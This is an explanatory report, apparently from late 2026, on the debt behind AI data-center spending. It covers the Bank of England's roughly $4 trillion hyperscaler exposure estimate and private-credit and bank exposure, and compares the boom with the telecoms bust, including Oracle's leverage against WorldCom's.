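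Concern about demand returned on December 4, when Oracle's shares fell 7.8 percent after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20 percent. Xinhua put the Nasdaq Composite at 24,187 that day, slightly below its level after the election.

None of these accounts cites the November report on hidden debt as a cause. The commitments may have added to investors' general worry about AI spending, but most of the numbers were public before the shares fell.

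### The danger to the wider financial system

The Bank of England gave the clearest warning from a central bank in its November report, which put the potential exposure of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX at slightly more than $4 trillion. This figure is broader than the $3.2 trillion count of hidden debt because it covers debt the companies have issued as well as leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). The Bank did not present the sum as a likely loss (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026). Its main concern was that the financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so that trouble in one place could spread to others.

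AI borrowing can also affect other borrowers even if no one defaults. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh said the volume of technology bonds was crowding out other debt and helping to push up Treasury yields. Higher Treasury yields make borrowing more expensive for households, governments and companies that have nothing to do with AI.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) was less worried in April. Its *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) listed private credit among the weaknesses that were growing but might be less urgent than high government debt. But The New Arab reported that the IMF also warned that inflation from the war could tighten funding and strain private credit and AI borrowers. Interest rates have since risen and funding has tightened, so the IMF might rank these risks differently now.

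The amounts banks and funds have lent suggest that an AI slump would not cause a banking crisis. BIS economists estimated in January that private credit funds had lent more than $200 billion to AI-related companies. If the funds lost a third of $200 billion, they would lose about $67 billion. That is 3 to 4 percent of all private credit worldwide, which the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, estimates at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

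Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026), which summarizes the board's estimates, puts banks' direct exposure to private credit at about $220 billion, including credit lines that funds have not yet used. Commercial estimates range from $270 billion to $500 billion. Most of this exposure is unrelated to AI, and US banks alone have more than $2 trillion of equity capital.

These figures leave out some important exposures. Banks also lend directly to data center projects, including the $18 billion for New Mexico and $38 billion for two other Oracle sites. Life insurers are typical buyers of QTS's private debt, and an insurer might also hold Oracle's bonds and a stake in a private credit fund. A slump could reduce the value of all three at once, and adding up the loans doesn't show this overlap.

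Shareholders would probably lose far more than lenders. The Nasdaq 100 companies lost $2 trillion in value in one day, about 30 times the $67 billion loan loss in this example. Large share losses can cause a recession if people spend less as a result, but they don't force anyone into default unless investors borrowed to buy the shares. So far, shareholders have borne most of the losses, and no large lender has failed.

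### Comparison with the telecoms bust

Telecoms companies spent heavily on fiber-optic networks in the late 1990s, expecting internet traffic to keep growing very fast. WorldCom, one of the largest, helped spread a claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was really doubling about once a year. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in 2002 that telecoms companies worldwide had borrowed more than $1 trillion between 1998 and 2001. Many of them failed, including WorldCom in July 2002.

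| | Telecoms, 2000 to 2002 | AI data centers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | More than $1tn of borrowing in four years | More than $305bn of bonds from large cloud companies in 2026 alone |
| Cash flow | Many new network companies had never made a profit | Large cloud companies have big profits but little or negative free cash flow |
| Use of the assets | Less than 5% of US long-distance fiber carried traffic | Cloud companies say demand exceeds supply |
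| Asset life | Decades for fiber | About six years for chips, decades for buildings |

The large cloud companies are much stronger than the telecoms companies that failed. Alphabet and Microsoft could stop most new construction and still have highly profitable businesses, whereas many fiber companies had only a network that few customers used. Today's chips are also in use, so a bust would happen only if demand fell or grew too slowly to fill the capacity still on order.

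Oracle compares less favorably. WorldCom had about $41 billion of debt, or about 1.2 times the $35 billion of revenue it reported for 2001. Oracle's $125.3 billion of debt is about 1.6 times its revenue at the latest quarterly rate, not counting leases that haven't begun. Oracle's software business is far more profitable than WorldCom's telephone business was, and WorldCom had hidden billions of dollars of expenses through fraud. But even a profitable company can struggle to repay this much debt if its largest customer stops paying.

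Chips would also lose value much faster than fiber did. After the bust, other companies bought unused fiber cheaply and used it years later, once traffic had grown enough to need it. A chip that sat idle for five years would have little value left. Buildings and power connections would keep more of their value, so a lender with a claim on a data center is better protected than one with a claim on the chips inside it. Harrow's landlord could wait for demand to recover if its lenders were willing to give it time.

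The telecoms failures did not bring down the banking system. Greenspan partly credited default swaps and similar contracts, which had spread the losses among many investors. Six years later, the same kind of contract had concentrated so much mortgage risk at the insurer AIG that the US government had to rescue it. Spreading AI debt among funds, insurers and banks could make the losses easier to bear, unless the same few institutions have taken on too much of the risk.
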